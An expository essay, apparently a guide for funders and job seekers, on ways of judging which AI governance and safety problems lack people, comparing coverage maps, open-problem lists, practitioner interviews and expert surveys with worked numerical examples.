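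Both measures are also uninformative about rare topics, which a search for gaps is meant to find. A coder who marked all 684 federal documents as not mentioning multi-agent risks would agree with the model on 98.7% of them while missing all nine that do. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, but can look alarmingly low as a result. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study that classified incidents involving AI agents, two coders agreed on 91% of cases in a first screening but had a kappa of only 0.47. Most incidents fell into one category, so chance alone would have produced agreement on about 83%.

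A better way to check a topic that seems to have little coverage is to reread documents that the model scored as not mentioning it. Suppose that people reread 50 of the 675 federal documents with no recorded mention of multi-agent risks and find that the model was right about all of them. At the 95% confidence level, it could still have missed nearly 40 others, four times as many as it found. To rule out nine or more missed documents, people would have to reread about 190 without finding an error. Searching the full text for words such as "agents" would take less time, but it would miss documents that describe the problem in other terms.

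By contrast, most of the errors that the MIT team has reported overstate coverage. Its model tends to find coverage where a document merely uses the language of governance. This inflates the count for "governance failure", meaning regulation that fails to keep pace with AI. A document should count there only if it explains how oversight might fail, but the model also counts ordinary descriptions of oversight. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's dashboard warned readers not to rely on that row's high count. Hung and colleagues nevertheless report good coverage of governance failure in 107 documents, more than for any other risk. That number is not a reliable guide for anyone looking for work on improving weak regulation.

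A much smaller map, made by hand, supports some of the findings about rows with little coverage. For *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, one analyst scored 21 laws, frameworks and other governance instruments against 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average was 0.64, and economic and societal risks scored close to zero. Companies' own policies had the strongest coverage of risks from the most advanced AI, but they are not among the federal documents Hung and colleagues studied. One person's scores are a weak check on accuracy, but they are not subject to the language model's systematic errors.

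### Counts of research papers

Maps of research papers mostly cover technical work, even when the maps' titles suggest otherwise. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities. It defined governance research as technical and applied work on safety and reliability, so its counts do not show how many people study treaties, liability or regulation.

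ETO's counts cover far more research. *The state of global AI safety research* found that American universities and companies led the field and that Chinese organizations were less prominent than in other kinds of AI research. This is compatible with the complaint that McAleese's headcount missed many Chinese groups, because a small share of a field can still be many people. The second edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, drew on a collection of hundreds of millions of articles and extended the data to the end of 2023. It found that safety research was growing fast, with an especially large jump in 2023, but was still a tiny part of AI research.

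That small share does not establish how many more safety researchers the world needs. Most AI research concerns applications and performance, and nobody has shown what the ratio of safety research to other AI research should be. The share is also of little use to a funder choosing between two governance problems. The data are nearly three years old, and the field has grown quickly since.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divided technical safety research more finely. It grouped papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 by their approach to safety. IAPS gives the number of papers as 61 on its website, while another published summary gives 80. Two approaches had no papers: the safety of interacting AI systems, and methods for making a model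 less dangerous even if its goals conflict with its developer's.

The first of those zeros depends on how narrowly the category was defined. IAPS found papers on how AI systems interact, particularly from DeepMind, but none specifically about making those interactions safe. Under a slightly looser definition, some of these papers would have counted. The map also covers only what three companies chose to publish, and it is now mainly of historical interest.

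### Adding columns

Counting documents by topic can hide gaps within a topic. International development researchers address this with evidence gap maps. The rows are interventions, such as cash payments or school meals, and the columns are outcomes, such as income or school attendance. Each cell lists the studies that test that intervention's effect on that outcome, often with a rating of their quality.

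An invented example for AI governance might look like this, with the number of studies in each cell:

| Intervention | Companies disclose more | Officials detect violations | Serious accidents fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory incident reporting | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Liability for damage | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Treaty inspections | 0 | 5 | 0 |

A plain count would make incident reporting the best-covered topic, with 13 studies, but the columns show that only one of them is about whether reporting prevents accidents, which is presumably its purpose. Some empty cells don't indicate a staffing shortage. Liability law mainly lets injured people sue, so it matters little that there are no studies on whether it helps officials detect violations. There are no studies of how treaty inspections affect accidents because no inspections have yet taken place under an AI treaty. Hiring more evaluators would not fill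 that cell, though hiring people to design the inspections might eventually make such studies possible.

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) proposes a preliminary taxonomy of measures against AI risk, with four broad categories. An analyst could start with these as the rows of a table, but would need to divide each one further before using it to choose a project.

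Hung and colleagues used sectors of the economy as their second dimension and added a measure of need, taken from an MIT survey of 272 experts. For each pair of a risk and a sector, they calculated

gap = (v − 1) ÷ 4 − s,

where v is the experts' rating of the sector's vulnerability to the risk, from 1 to 5, and s is the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, and 20% of the documents that mention fraud also mention finance. With a rating of 5, the gap is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. When the paper combined the gaps for all 24 risks, finance came out furthest behind.

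The subtraction puts an expert's rating and a share of documents on the same scale, though there is no established way to convert one into the other. Most gaps are positive because sectors usually get middling or high ratings and few documents mention every sector. The paper therefore treats the results only as a ranking. Even the ranking is doubtful for finance, because banks operate under a large body of general regulation that AGORA excludes.

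### From few documents to few people

To treat a thin row as evidence of a small workforce, an analyst has to assume something about how work becomes documents. The relation is

documents on the map = people × documents per person × share made public × share the map captures.

Suppose a map shows 10 documents on one problem and 40 on another. The second problem has four times as many people working on it only if the other three terms are the same for both. If people working on the first problem average one long report every two years and people working on the second average two short briefs a year, 20 people on each would produce 10 and 40 documents a year. Weighting documents by length would help a little, but page counts are also a poor measure of effort.

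The number of laws on a problem is an even weaker guide than the number of papers to how many people work on it. Hung and colleagues found only nine federal documents that mention multi-agent risks, yet one research report they cite on those risks, from 2025, has more than 20 authors. The low count accurately reflects what federal officials and legislators have written, but it does not show that researchers have ignored the subject. The shortage may be of people who can turn the research into proposals.

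Conversely, a document may represent very little work on AI. The federal set includes a section of a flood-forecasting law that sets up hydrology fellowships and mentions AI as a possible research priority. Hung and colleagues count every document once, so this section has the same weight as a major executive order.

Delays in publication and enactment make growing areas look less staffed than they are. McAleese estimated that non-technical staff grew fivefold between 2022 and 2025, a rate at which a workforce more than doubles in 18 months (√5 ≈ 2.2). If research takes 18 months to reach print, a count of this year's papers reflects less than half of the current workforce. Under the logarithmic model, relying on that count would overestimate the value of the next worker by a factor of about 2.2. Part of the estimated growth came from better searching, so the true error is probably smaller.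 Laws can take longer than papers. The hydrology section took 664 days to go from proposal to enactment, although AGORA includes proposed laws, which reduces this problem for American federal work.

A map cannot show a gap for a problem that has no row. FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance* reported 23 kinds of risk when the MIT team released the database behind its taxonomy, and there are now 24. Before the team added the extra row, a map based on the taxonomy would not have shown separately how many documents covered that risk.

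Most of the problems a governance researcher might choose are missing for a different reason. The taxonomy lists harms, while incident reporting, treaty verification and liability are ways of dealing with harms. A law that requires companies to report accidents could count towards several rows or none, depending on which risks its text describes. AGORA has a separate set of categories for governance strategies, which suits these problems better. An analyst can also add a row for documents that fit nowhere else, and reading those documents sometimes reveals a topic missing from the taxonomy.

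## Lists of open problems and research agendas

Lists of open problems are a good place to find problems missing from a coverage map, because people who work in a field write down what they think nobody has solved. An open-problem list is a published catalogue of unanswered questions or undone tasks. A research agenda is usually such a list with an argument for why the questions matter. Experts compile both from their own judgement, sometimes checking it against the literature, and the results range from a dozen questions to several hundred.

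An entry on one of these lists means only that someone considers the problem unsolved. Job seekers like the lists because every entry seems to need more people, but hundreds may already be working on a listed problem. Any list of open problems in medicine would include a cure for cancer, for example, even though the field already has many researchers.

Some open problems in AI are crowded too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) calls for better benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI models can do. It also describes capability tests as almost ubiquitous, and reports that researchers regularly release new benchmarks, which developers then game or models soon master. Benchmarking stays on the list largely because models keep improving and laboratory tests predict real-world behaviour badly, and neither reason implies that few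 people work on it.

### One author or one organization

The simplest way to make a list is for one person to write down what seems important. Dafoe wrote most of *AI Governance* (2018), the field's best-known early agenda, with contributions from colleagues. He sorted the questions into three clusters: what AI could become able to do; how companies, governments and publics would behave; and what institutions people would ideally build. He concentrated on extreme risks because he was writing for readers who prioritize them. He warned that he had covered some topics too briefly because they lay outside his expertise, so a problem that gets only a short passage may not be a small one. He deliberately gave no strong advice on what to work on first.

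An author's opinions shape both the topics on a list and the questions under each topic. Barnard and Robertson drew on other people's lists for *AI governance and strategy*, but chose the questions that seemed most important to Barnard. Barnard doubts that international agreements on AI will matter much, so most of the questions under that heading are about whether such agreements can work at all, such as why the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals succeeded. An author who believed in agreements would probably have listed questions about how to write one. Barnard and Robertson disclosed at the start that neither of them had held a job in AI governance.

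An organization can widen the range of a list by collecting ideas from its staff. *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021) did this at GovAI, with topics as far apart as nuclear safety in China and AI's effect on inequality. Each idea represents only its writer's view, and Anderljung and Carlier did not claim that any was a top priority. Some would take a few months and others several years, so the number of ideas on a subject is a poor guide to how many people could work on it. GovAI's later collection, *AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and von Knebel, 2024), has 78 questions on subjects that include whistleblower protection, incident monitoring at AI companies and shareholder activism.

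### A grid of capacities and targets

A team can rely less on what its members happen to think of by first agreeing on a taxonomy and then looking for problems in every part of it. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) did this in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, which covers technical analysis and tools that help people govern AI. They searched the literature, held a focus group of five and consulted more than 30 people. A revised version appeared in a journal in April 2025.

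Their grid sets six capacities, the things that people need to be able to do in order to govern AI, against four targets.

| Capacity | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating AI systems and their effects on society |
| Access | Letting outsiders study systems and obtain relevant data |
| Verification | Checking what developers claim about their systems |
| Security | Protecting systems and their parts from theft and tampering |
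| Operationalization | Turning legal and ethical goals into technical procedures |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI development and its effects change |

The targets are data, compute (the chips and other hardware that AI runs on), models and algorithms, and deployment (the use of AI systems in the real world).

A reader picks a capacity and a target and looks up the questions listed under both. For example, questions 41 to 44, under access and deployment, concern how outsiders could study logs and other data from people's use of an AI system without exposing private conversations. From these questions, a job seeker could learn that the problem calls for expertise in privacy technology and that a solution would help researchers measure AI's effects on its users, but not whether ten people at one company have already spent two years on it. Companies hold the logs, so their own staff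 are the most likely to have made progress and may have published none of it.

The grid makes it harder to overlook an unfashionable combination, such as security and data, but it excludes nontechnical questions, such as who should pay when an AI system causes damage. The number of questions in a cell also doesn't measure need. The cell for verification and compute has six questions and the cell for access and deployment has four, but the difference may only reflect how finely someone divided the subject.

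*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns against treating the length of a list as a measure of neglect. The paper reviews the literature on each stage of managing risks from the most advanced general-purpose AI: planning, identifying risks, analysing them, deciding which are acceptable, and reducing the rest. In its authors' view, many of the open problems are visible only because earlier researchers made enough progress to uncover them. Areas with few listed problems may not yet be understood well enough for anyone to say what the problems are. A funder who ranked areas by number of entries could therefore send new staff to the areas that already have the most staff.

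Ziosi and colleagues add two things that most lists lack. They name who is best placed to act on each problem, such as developers, regulators or standards bodies, and they sort the problems by type. A funder can use the types as a rough guide to whom to hire:

- If scientists disagree about the answer, the problem probably needs researchers.
- If AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, it needs people who know both well enough to write standards.
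- If everyone agrees on what to do but organizations don't do it, it needs auditors, regulators or managers, and another research paper will probably change little.

To keep the project manageable, however, the paper leaves out recording and reporting, monitoring and review, and communication. A reader who searches it for work on reporting and finds none could easily mistake this choice of scope for a finding about the field.

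### Questions from scenarios

A list can also start from possible futures. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an agenda from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, contains about 400 questions organized around four scenarios:

- **Off Switch and Halt:** countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use them.
- **US National Project:** the American government races to develop advanced AI and control it alone.
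- **Light-Touch:** private companies carry on with little government intervention.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** countries slow AI down by threatening to sabotage one another's projects.

For each scenario, the MIRI team considered what would make it viable, what its main difficulties were, how to reduce them, and what success would look like. The points they could not settle became research questions. Threat of Sabotage, for instance, works only if AI projects are secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but open enough for rival states to watch and disrupt the projects. One research question is therefore whether security at the leading projects will fall within that range. Someone filling in the security row of a grid would probably not think of this question, because the aim there is simply to make systems more secure.

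The price of this method is that a question is worth only as much as the scenarios it belongs to. If P(s) is the probability of scenario s and v(s) is the value of having the answer in that scenario, the expected value of the answer is

P(1) · v(1) + P(2) · v(2) + P(3) · v(3) + P(4) · v(4).

One question in the MIRI team's agenda is which computing hardware governments would need to monitor after a halt begins. If the answer is useful only in that scenario, someone who gives a halt a 40% chance should value the answer eight times as highly as someone who gives it 5% but agrees about everything else. The MIRI team regards a halt as the most credible way to avoid human extinction and devotes most of the agenda to it. Readers who think a halt is very unlikely should rank many of those questions much lower, and may prefer the agenda's separate group of questions that are useful in several scenarios,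 such as how many AI chips the world has.

The team also admits that many of its 400 questions are still one or two steps away from a well-defined project. Someone would first have to turn these into projects, so fewer than 400 are ready for a researcher to take on.

### Agreement among many parties

The Singapore Consensus began as a draft based on earlier lists of research priorities and the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science that 29 governments support. The draft went to a steering committee of 14 and to everyone attending a conference in Singapore in May 2026, then was revised over several rounds of comments. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

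An entry that remains after this many people have reviewed the list is unlikely to reflect only one person's interests. But a process that looks for broad agreement also favours problems that are already well known, and it tends to exclude proposals that would seriously harm some participants' interests. Casper and Mindermann emphasize research that rival companies and countries can cooperate on without giving up much. The companies' staff would have been unlikely to accept a halt to frontier development, even if the subject had been eligible.

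The organizers excluded AI policy research, so the absence of liability law or treaty design from their list is no evidence about whether either is understaffed. The list covers four areas: risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control of systems after release, and society's resilience to failures and misuse. A few entries overlap with governance, such as shared incident reporting. In others, the missing work is something other than research. On AI-generated sexual abuse images of children, for example, Casper and Mindermann judge the science comparatively mature and see the main obstacle as getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards.

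For a funder looking for neglected problems, the disputed entries on a single author's list may be more promising than the consensus entries. Fewer people are likely to have acted on the disputed entries, though these are also more likely to be bad ideas.

### Turning a list into evidence of a gap

To find out whether anyone is working on the listed problems, an analyst has to add information from other sources, which takes four steps.

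1. **Merge duplicates.** MIRI's team lists one question about protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and another about protecting secret algorithms. The same security engineers could work on both, so for counting people they are a single problem. Similar wording can also hide a real difference. Access to users' logs and access to a model for safety tests both count as "access", but they need different skills.
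2. **Search for active projects on each item.** Useful places include grant databases, organizations' project pages and recent preprints, and the search should use the terms of neighbouring fields too. A list's own references are only a start. Barnard and Robertson offer more than most, since they describe past work on each theme. They report, for example, that they found no good empirical work on how changes in liability law affect accident rates in industries such as oil, where accidents are rare but large.
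3. **Contact the authors.** They often know about projects that nobody has announced. Anderljung and Carlier asked readers to get in touch before starting on an idea, even if they wanted no help, so that GovAI could prevent duplicated effort. Authors may also know who tried a problem and gave up, and why.
4. **Date the result.** In 2018 Dafoe called scholarly attention to the AI revolution negligible, which is no longer true. If a field grows as fast as McAleese estimated for this one, a count that is two years old leaves out about two-thirds of the people now working in it.

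An invented example shows how much the second and third steps matter. Suppose that 40 problems remain after merging, and that 20 of them have a team at work. If the search finds 70% of the teams, or 14, then 26 problems appear unstaffed, but six of those (23%) have a team. If the people who compiled the lists know about half of the teams that the search missed, contacting them reveals three more. That leaves 23 problems that appear unstaffed, of which three (13%) have a team. The other 20 have no team, but the search does not estimate k, the constant for importance and tractability, so some of them may not be worth staffing.

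### The same problem on several lists

If a problem appears on many lists, it probably matters and remains unsolved, but people may well be working on it already. A topic that attracts many list-makers probably attracts researchers too.

A problem's recurrence across lists is weaker evidence of its importance when the lists share authors, and the recent ones share several. Stephen Casper co-wrote the papers led by Reuel and by Ziosi and was a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus. Yoshua Bengio, Ben Bucknall, Alan Chan, Lisa Soder and Sara Hooker contributed to both Reuel's paper and the Consensus. Markus Anderljung, who compiled both GovAI lists with colleagues, also co-wrote Reuel's paper. Lists also borrow directly from one another. The MIRI team names Reuel's paper as one of the two earlier works most similar to its own, and the Consensus draws on existing priority lists.

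A problem's appearance on several lists can be much weaker evidence of its importance when the lists share an author. Suppose that a typical list includes an important problem with a probability of 80% and a minor one with a probability of 30%. An important problem is then (0.8 ÷ 0.3)³, or about 19, times as likely as a minor one to appear on three independent lists. If one person chose the problems for all three, the lists amount to one opinion, and the ratio falls to 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7. Real lists with a shared author fall somewhere in between, because co-authors and reviewers also influence the contents.

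Outsiders' access to AI systems, for example, is one of Reuel and colleagues' six capacities, and Casper and Mindermann call for secure facilities where third parties can test models. Green-Lowe, writing as an advocate, also lists researchers' access to models among the ideas that need more work. His entry adds more evidence than another list coauthored by Casper would, but it is not fully independent because he also reads the research community's papers.

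Recurrence over many years is also ambiguous. Dafoe's 2018 agenda, for instance, included ways to verify compliance with agreements, and the newer lists still do. A problem can stay open for eight years because few people have tried to solve it, or because many have tried and found it very hard. A funder should probably hire in the first case and may want to stay away in the second. The lists look the same in both cases, so the funder can only tell them apart by counting the people who have worked on the problem.

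### Orphaned policies

Green-Lowe's catalogue, written in 2025, is closer to direct evidence about staffing. It covers eleven "orphaned" policies, ideas that somebody has proposed but that nobody is taking to the people who could put them into practice. Most open-problem lists record questions without answers. Green-Lowe recorded proposals for which, as far as he knew, nobody had done the next piece of work, and he described that work for each one. Three examples show how specific the missing work can be:

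- **Windfall clause.** GovAI proposed in 2020 that AI companies should promise in advance to share most of the profits from transformative AI with the rest of humanity. Nobody had drafted the text for a company's charter or bylaws, or tried to persuade a particular company to adopt it.
- **Antitrust waiver.** Competing companies may fear prosecution if they meet to agree on minimum safety standards. A 2021 proposal would have the American government promise not to prosecute them for it, but nobody had drafted the letter for the official who would have to sign it.
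- **Compulsory insurance.** Supporters want AI developers to carry a minimum amount of insurance, but Green-Lowe's own organization never worked out a satisfactory amount. He suggested that volunteers study insurers' practices and ask an insurance company or actuary for a price.

A corporate lawyer, an antitrust lawyer or an actuary could find a project here, but someone who wanted to write another general paper on AI regulation could not. Green-Lowe knew of no issue in AI safety that already had enough people drafting proposals or lobbying for them, though general ideas seemed plentiful to him. The American government received 10,068 comments when it asked for input on its AI Action Plan.

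Drafting also raises questions that researchers working from the literature are likely to miss. When Green-Lowe's organization promoted its model bill, people kept asking which department should run the proposed new office. The obvious candidate was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but its staff explained that it was not a regulator and didn't want to enforce safety rules. Green-Lowe concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office, and doubted that he would have learned this from a literature review.

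"Orphaned" is too strong a word for some of the entries, which Green-Lowe judged to have too few people working on them rather than none. A law professor had already published a detailed analysis of strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had not been careless, but Green-Lowe found no text that each state's legislature could adopt. A senator had introduced a bill related to monitoring large collections of AI chips, which would require some chips to reveal their location. Green-Lowe relied on his own knowledge of the field and invited readers to correct him, so the catalogue still needs to be checked against active projects, like any other list.

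One reader accepted that many ideas had no drafter but denied that this was a problem. He argued that a good pipeline should discard ideas at every stage, so proposals should far outnumber drafts. A few policies probably do most of the good, while others that look promising turn out to be impractical or harmful. Of the eleven ideas in the catalogue, he judged only three clearly good and urgent: the antitrust waiver, an international hotline for AI crises, and chip monitoring. He considered the windfall clause good but not urgent, had doubts about six others, and gave no verdict on strict liability. If he was right, the backlog is closer to three projects than to eleven, but these were quick opinions from someone who said he was not a policy professional.

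Green-Lowe replied that he objected to spending five or ten times as much time on ideas as on drafting, not to having five or ten times as many ideas as drafts. The two positions are compatible if drafting is much slower. For example, if an idea takes a week to propose and ten weeks to turn into a bill, the field could draft only one idea in ten and still spend equal time on each stage.

They disagree more about whether anyone is discarding ideas. Green-Lowe saw no process for comparing the ideas, choosing a few and writing the legislation, and he knew of no organization that specialized in turning general proposals into bills. If an idea has no drafter, someone may have examined and rejected it, or nobody may have examined it. An analyst can tell which only by finding a record of the rejection or asking the people who would have rejected it.

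## Asking practitioners and experts

People who work in AI governance know things that no list or map records, such as which posts stayed empty after three rounds of applications and which projects were quietly dropped. An analyst can collect this knowledge through interviews, in which a few people explain their answers at length, or through surveys, in which many people score the same items. Both methods are better for learning what people think matters than for learning who is working on it.

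### What employers can see

Two rounds of conversations from 2023 show what interviews can produce, although the findings are now dated. In the first, an interviewer spoke to a few people hiring at research organizations, think tanks and AI companies, and to two others about technical work. All the employers wanted people who could do policy development, which means turning a general aim into a concrete proposal for what a government or company should do. Demand was high because opportunities to get policies adopted had become more frequent. Supply was low because few people can both judge whether a policy would do good overall and work out exactly who inside an institution would have to do what. On the technical side, the scarcest people were researchers who could make a badly defined question, such as how good decentralized AI training will get, precise enough to answer.

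The employer interviews are useful evidence about skills because employers could explain why they were short of people, which a headcount map cannot show. However, the findings need to specify which country they apply to. As one reader pointed out, someone well qualified to develop policy in Britain may be badly underqualified to do it in the United States, India or China. The interviewer also warned that an employer's interest in a kind of candidate did not mean that a post was about to open.

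The second interviewer spoke one-to-one with several AI governance professionals over a few weeks and drew up a list of five priority areas: tests of dangerous capabilities in AI models, governance of computing hardware, security, policies on publishing research and sharing models, and explaining catastrophic risk to policymakers and the public. The list included the skills missing in each area, such as hardware expertise for hardware governance and information security expertise for security. The interviewer said that the method was not rigorous, that the list probably favoured topics the interviewer already valued, and that it deliberately left some topics out. A topic's absence from the list is therefore not evidence of its importance or staffing level. The list has also aged, since it put capability tests first in 2023 and by 2026 Casper and Mindermann described such tests as almost ubiquitous.

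Employers have a further limitation as witnesses, which would remain if somebody repeated the interviews tomorrow. Before a hiring manager can report a shortage, four things have to happen:

1. Someone notices the problem.
2. An organization decides to work on it.
3. A funder agrees to pay for a post.
4. The organization fails to fill the post.

A problem that stalls at any of the first three steps never produces a vacancy. The windfall clause in Green-Lowe's catalogue, for example, needs a corporate lawyer to draft text for a company's charter. If no organization has created a post for such a lawyer, no hiring manager will report a shortage, and an analyst who interviews only hiring managers will conclude that there is none.

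Vacancies can also lead people to overestimate how much one more recruit would help. Suppose five think tanks each have one empty post for the same kind of policy researcher. If the first hires someone from the second, the second now has two empty posts and the total is still five. All the managers are reporting their vacancies accurately, but only hiring someone new to the field would reduce the total.

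An interviewer can partly get around this by asking employers about work for which they have no position. The interviewer can ask what they would start if a funder paid for two more people, which proposals they turned down last year and why, and who left without being replaced. These questions help identify problems that stalled at the second or third step, but not problems that nobody has noticed.

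### Counting opinions from interviews

Interviews with researchers rather than employers avoid the vacancy problem, but the answers are harder to count. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024. Among other questions, McLean asked which research direction or other activity would reduce existential risk the most, and told the experts to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others. This is good practice when looking for gaps, because experts who repeat the same colleague's view don't provide independent opinions.

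The experts McLean interviewed were most enthusiastic about three directions: working out what happens inside AI models, testing models from the outside, and governance research. "Governance research" is too broad to help a funder choose between incident reporting and liability law. McLean was studying the strategy of the whole field, so this breadth isn't a flaw in the interviews, but it shows how much the level of detail in a question limits the detail in the answer.

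McLean also explains that each count is a minimum, because the interviews did not all cover the same ground. If four of the 17 experts bring up a topic, at least four think it is worth mentioning, but the other 13 may agree, may disagree, or may not have reached the subject. An analyst who treats the count as a 13-to-four vote against the topic will underrate topics the interviewer did not ask about directly.

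### Scoring a fixed list

A survey solves this problem by asking everyone about the same items. The largest one specific to AI governance is the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* by Rethink Priorities, a think tank. Open Philanthropy commissioned it. Rethink Priorities sent it to 229 people in October and November 2022 and received 107 responses, a rate of 47%, which is high for this kind of survey.

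The main question was how respondents would feel about funding going to each of 53 "intermediate goals". Rethink Priorities defined these as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular project. In global health, the equivalent would be developing better malaria vaccines. Goals of this size are sensible for finding gaps because each could occupy a team without covering half the field.

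Asking about funding also comes closer to marginal priority than asking about importance, because a respondent who considers a goal vital can still oppose further funding if they think plenty of people already pursue it. But a respondent can also oppose funding because the goal seems unimportant, hopeless or harmful, and the answer doesn't show which reason applies. Rethink Priorities also asked respondents for their overall plan for surviving the arrival of very powerful AI, further goals, the probability of catastrophe, and when such AI would arrive. Its published description lists no question about how many people work on a goal. It shares the results only on request, and they are nearly four years old.

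O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, separated the reasons that a single question about funding runs together. For the think tank IAPS, they listed 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure. Experts chose the categories they knew and rated the areas within them from 1 to 5 on importance (whether solving the area's core problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm) and tractability (whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress). The survey then gave each area a score:

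promise = average importance × average tractability.

Forecasting which new abilities will appear as AI models grow scored highest, at 21.25 out of 25. Next came tests of whether models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (20.22), tests for deception and scheming (20.19), monitoring of AI agents (19.70), and tests of hacking ability (19.13). All the areas concerned with interactions among several AI systems ranked in the top 30.

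Funders with more than $10 million may be more interested in a separate group of areas, which experts rated as highly important but not tractable with $10 million. The summary counts eight of these areas, but the table in the results lists nine. Most concern practical security, such as controlling access to models and protecting the software and hardware supply chain. Access control has the widest gap, with 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. One of the nine, understanding how language models reason, is also twelfth in the ranking by promise, so the boundary between the two groups is loose. The distinction is still useful because it separates problems that need a larger programme from problems that one more small team could help with.

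A more serious weakness of the survey is that each score is based on few ratings. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and the 53 who took part made 546 assessments, or about five per area. The report excludes 29 of the 105 areas because they had fewer than three ratings on either measure, but many of the remaining areas have only three or four.

One person can therefore change which area ranks first. The top area has an importance score of 5.00 from three people. If one of them had chosen 3 instead of 5, its promise score would have fallen from 21.25 to 18.4, and the area would have dropped to sixth place. The most-rated area, detecting abilities that models hide or that nobody has measured, was rated by 16 people, so the same change by one person would have lowered its score only from 18.59 to 18.06.

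A rough calculation shows how far chance alone could spread the scores. Assume that experts' ratings of an area have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The average of three ratings then has a standard error of 0.8 ÷ √3, or about 0.46. For an area with a true importance of 4.5 and a true tractability of 4, this gives the promise score a standard error of

18 × √((0.46 ÷ 4.5)² + (0.46 ÷ 4)²) ≈ 2.8.

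Two equally promising areas would then typically differ by about 4 points, almost as much as the 4.25 points between first and fifteenth place. The ranking can separate tests of dangerous capabilities from the theory of neural networks, which came near the bottom, but not the third area from the tenth.

The survey also leaves out almost all of governance, because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately excluded policy and institutions. Only 7% of the respondents who described their background gave public policy or governance as their main expertise. The survey is relevant here mainly for its scoring method, which a funder could apply to treaty verification or whistleblower protection.

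### Equal promise, unequal staff

The promise score multiplies importance by tractability but leaves out neglectedness, the third factor in the standard framework, so it can't identify understaffed areas on its own. For example, two areas that each score 4.5 for importance and 4 for tractability both get a promise score of 18, even if one has 5 people working on it and the other has 100.

The answer depends on what the experts meant by their tractability ratings. If they considered only how hard each problem is, and not who already works on it, the equal scores suggest that the two areas have the same k, the constant that combines importance and tractability in the logarithmic model. The next worker adds k/5 in area A and k/100 in area B, so a job seeker would do 20 times as much good in area A. The 105 people should be split evenly, with 52 or 53 in each area, so area A is short by about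 47.

But O'Brien and colleagues asked what another $10 million would achieve over two years, and a careful expert would answer by picturing the area as it is now. At 80,000 Hours' rate of $100,000 a person, that money would pay for 50 people. They would increase the staff of area A from 5 to 55 and multiply the logarithm's argument by 11, while in area B they would increase it from 100 to 150, a factor of only 1.5. If experts expected equal progress from the money in both areas, then

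k(A) × ln 11 = k(B) × ln 1.5,

so k(B) must be about 5.9 times k(A). The next worker is still worth more in area A, but only by a factor of about 3.4. Dividing the 105 people in proportion to k gives area A about 15, so it is short by 10 rather than 47.

Under both interpretations, the analyst needs the headcounts of 5 and 100, which the survey does not supply. If the headcounts were reversed, the same scores would show that area B is the one that lacks people. A funder who read only the ranking would have no reason to prefer either area.

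O'Brien and colleagues describe their top group of areas as undercapitalized relative to the risk, but they did not ask how much money or how many people each area had. Their closest evidence is that five of the 31 respondents who favoured tests of dangerous capabilities and similar work wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main bottleneck. Those five may well be right, but they are a small group, and researchers in most fields would say the same of their own field.

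Outside evidence makes a stronger case for one high-ranking area, the safety of interacting AI systems, because the maps of company papers and federal documents contain very little on it. High ratings and thin coverage together are a reason to count the people already working on the subject before funding more.

### A score that includes existing work

Some rankings do allow for work already under way. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, ranked projects for protecting AI systems and limiting the harm that AI could do to computer security. The lead organizations were RAND and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. They gathered the inputs in four stages:

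1. Researchers interviewed five senior experts, out of 30 they had invited, and drew up a list of 60 possible projects.
2. A workshop of 14 people from industry, government and civil society added ideas, merged duplicates and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5.
3. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take.
4. Two researchers searched publications, company blogs, code repositories and the web for existing efforts on each project over roughly the past five years. They counted only efforts aimed specifically at the project and large enough to make substantial progress, which ruled out student work and opinion pieces.

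The final list had 68 projects. Their score was

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The last term measures neglectedness. If four groups already work on a project, a fifth gets credit for one-fifth of the result. Adding 1 also avoids dividing by zero when no group works in an area.

The ranking by cost-effectiveness looks very different from the ranking by importance. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first for importance, and an online hub of trusted security tools and guidance came first for cost-effectiveness, but neither made the top ten in the other ranking. Only two projects made both top tens: systems for sharing information about threats and incidents (second for importance, sixth for cost-effectiveness) and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents (tenth for importance, fourth for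 cost-effectiveness). Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that the most important projects tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research, and that many are among the hardest to carry out.

A job seeker or small funder would probably find the second list more useful, and a government the first. But an item can rank high for cost-effectiveness just because it takes little effort. The hub may be at the top for that reason, even if the field doesn't badly need another 20 people working on it. Someone looking for understaffed problems would do better to read the three inputs separately.

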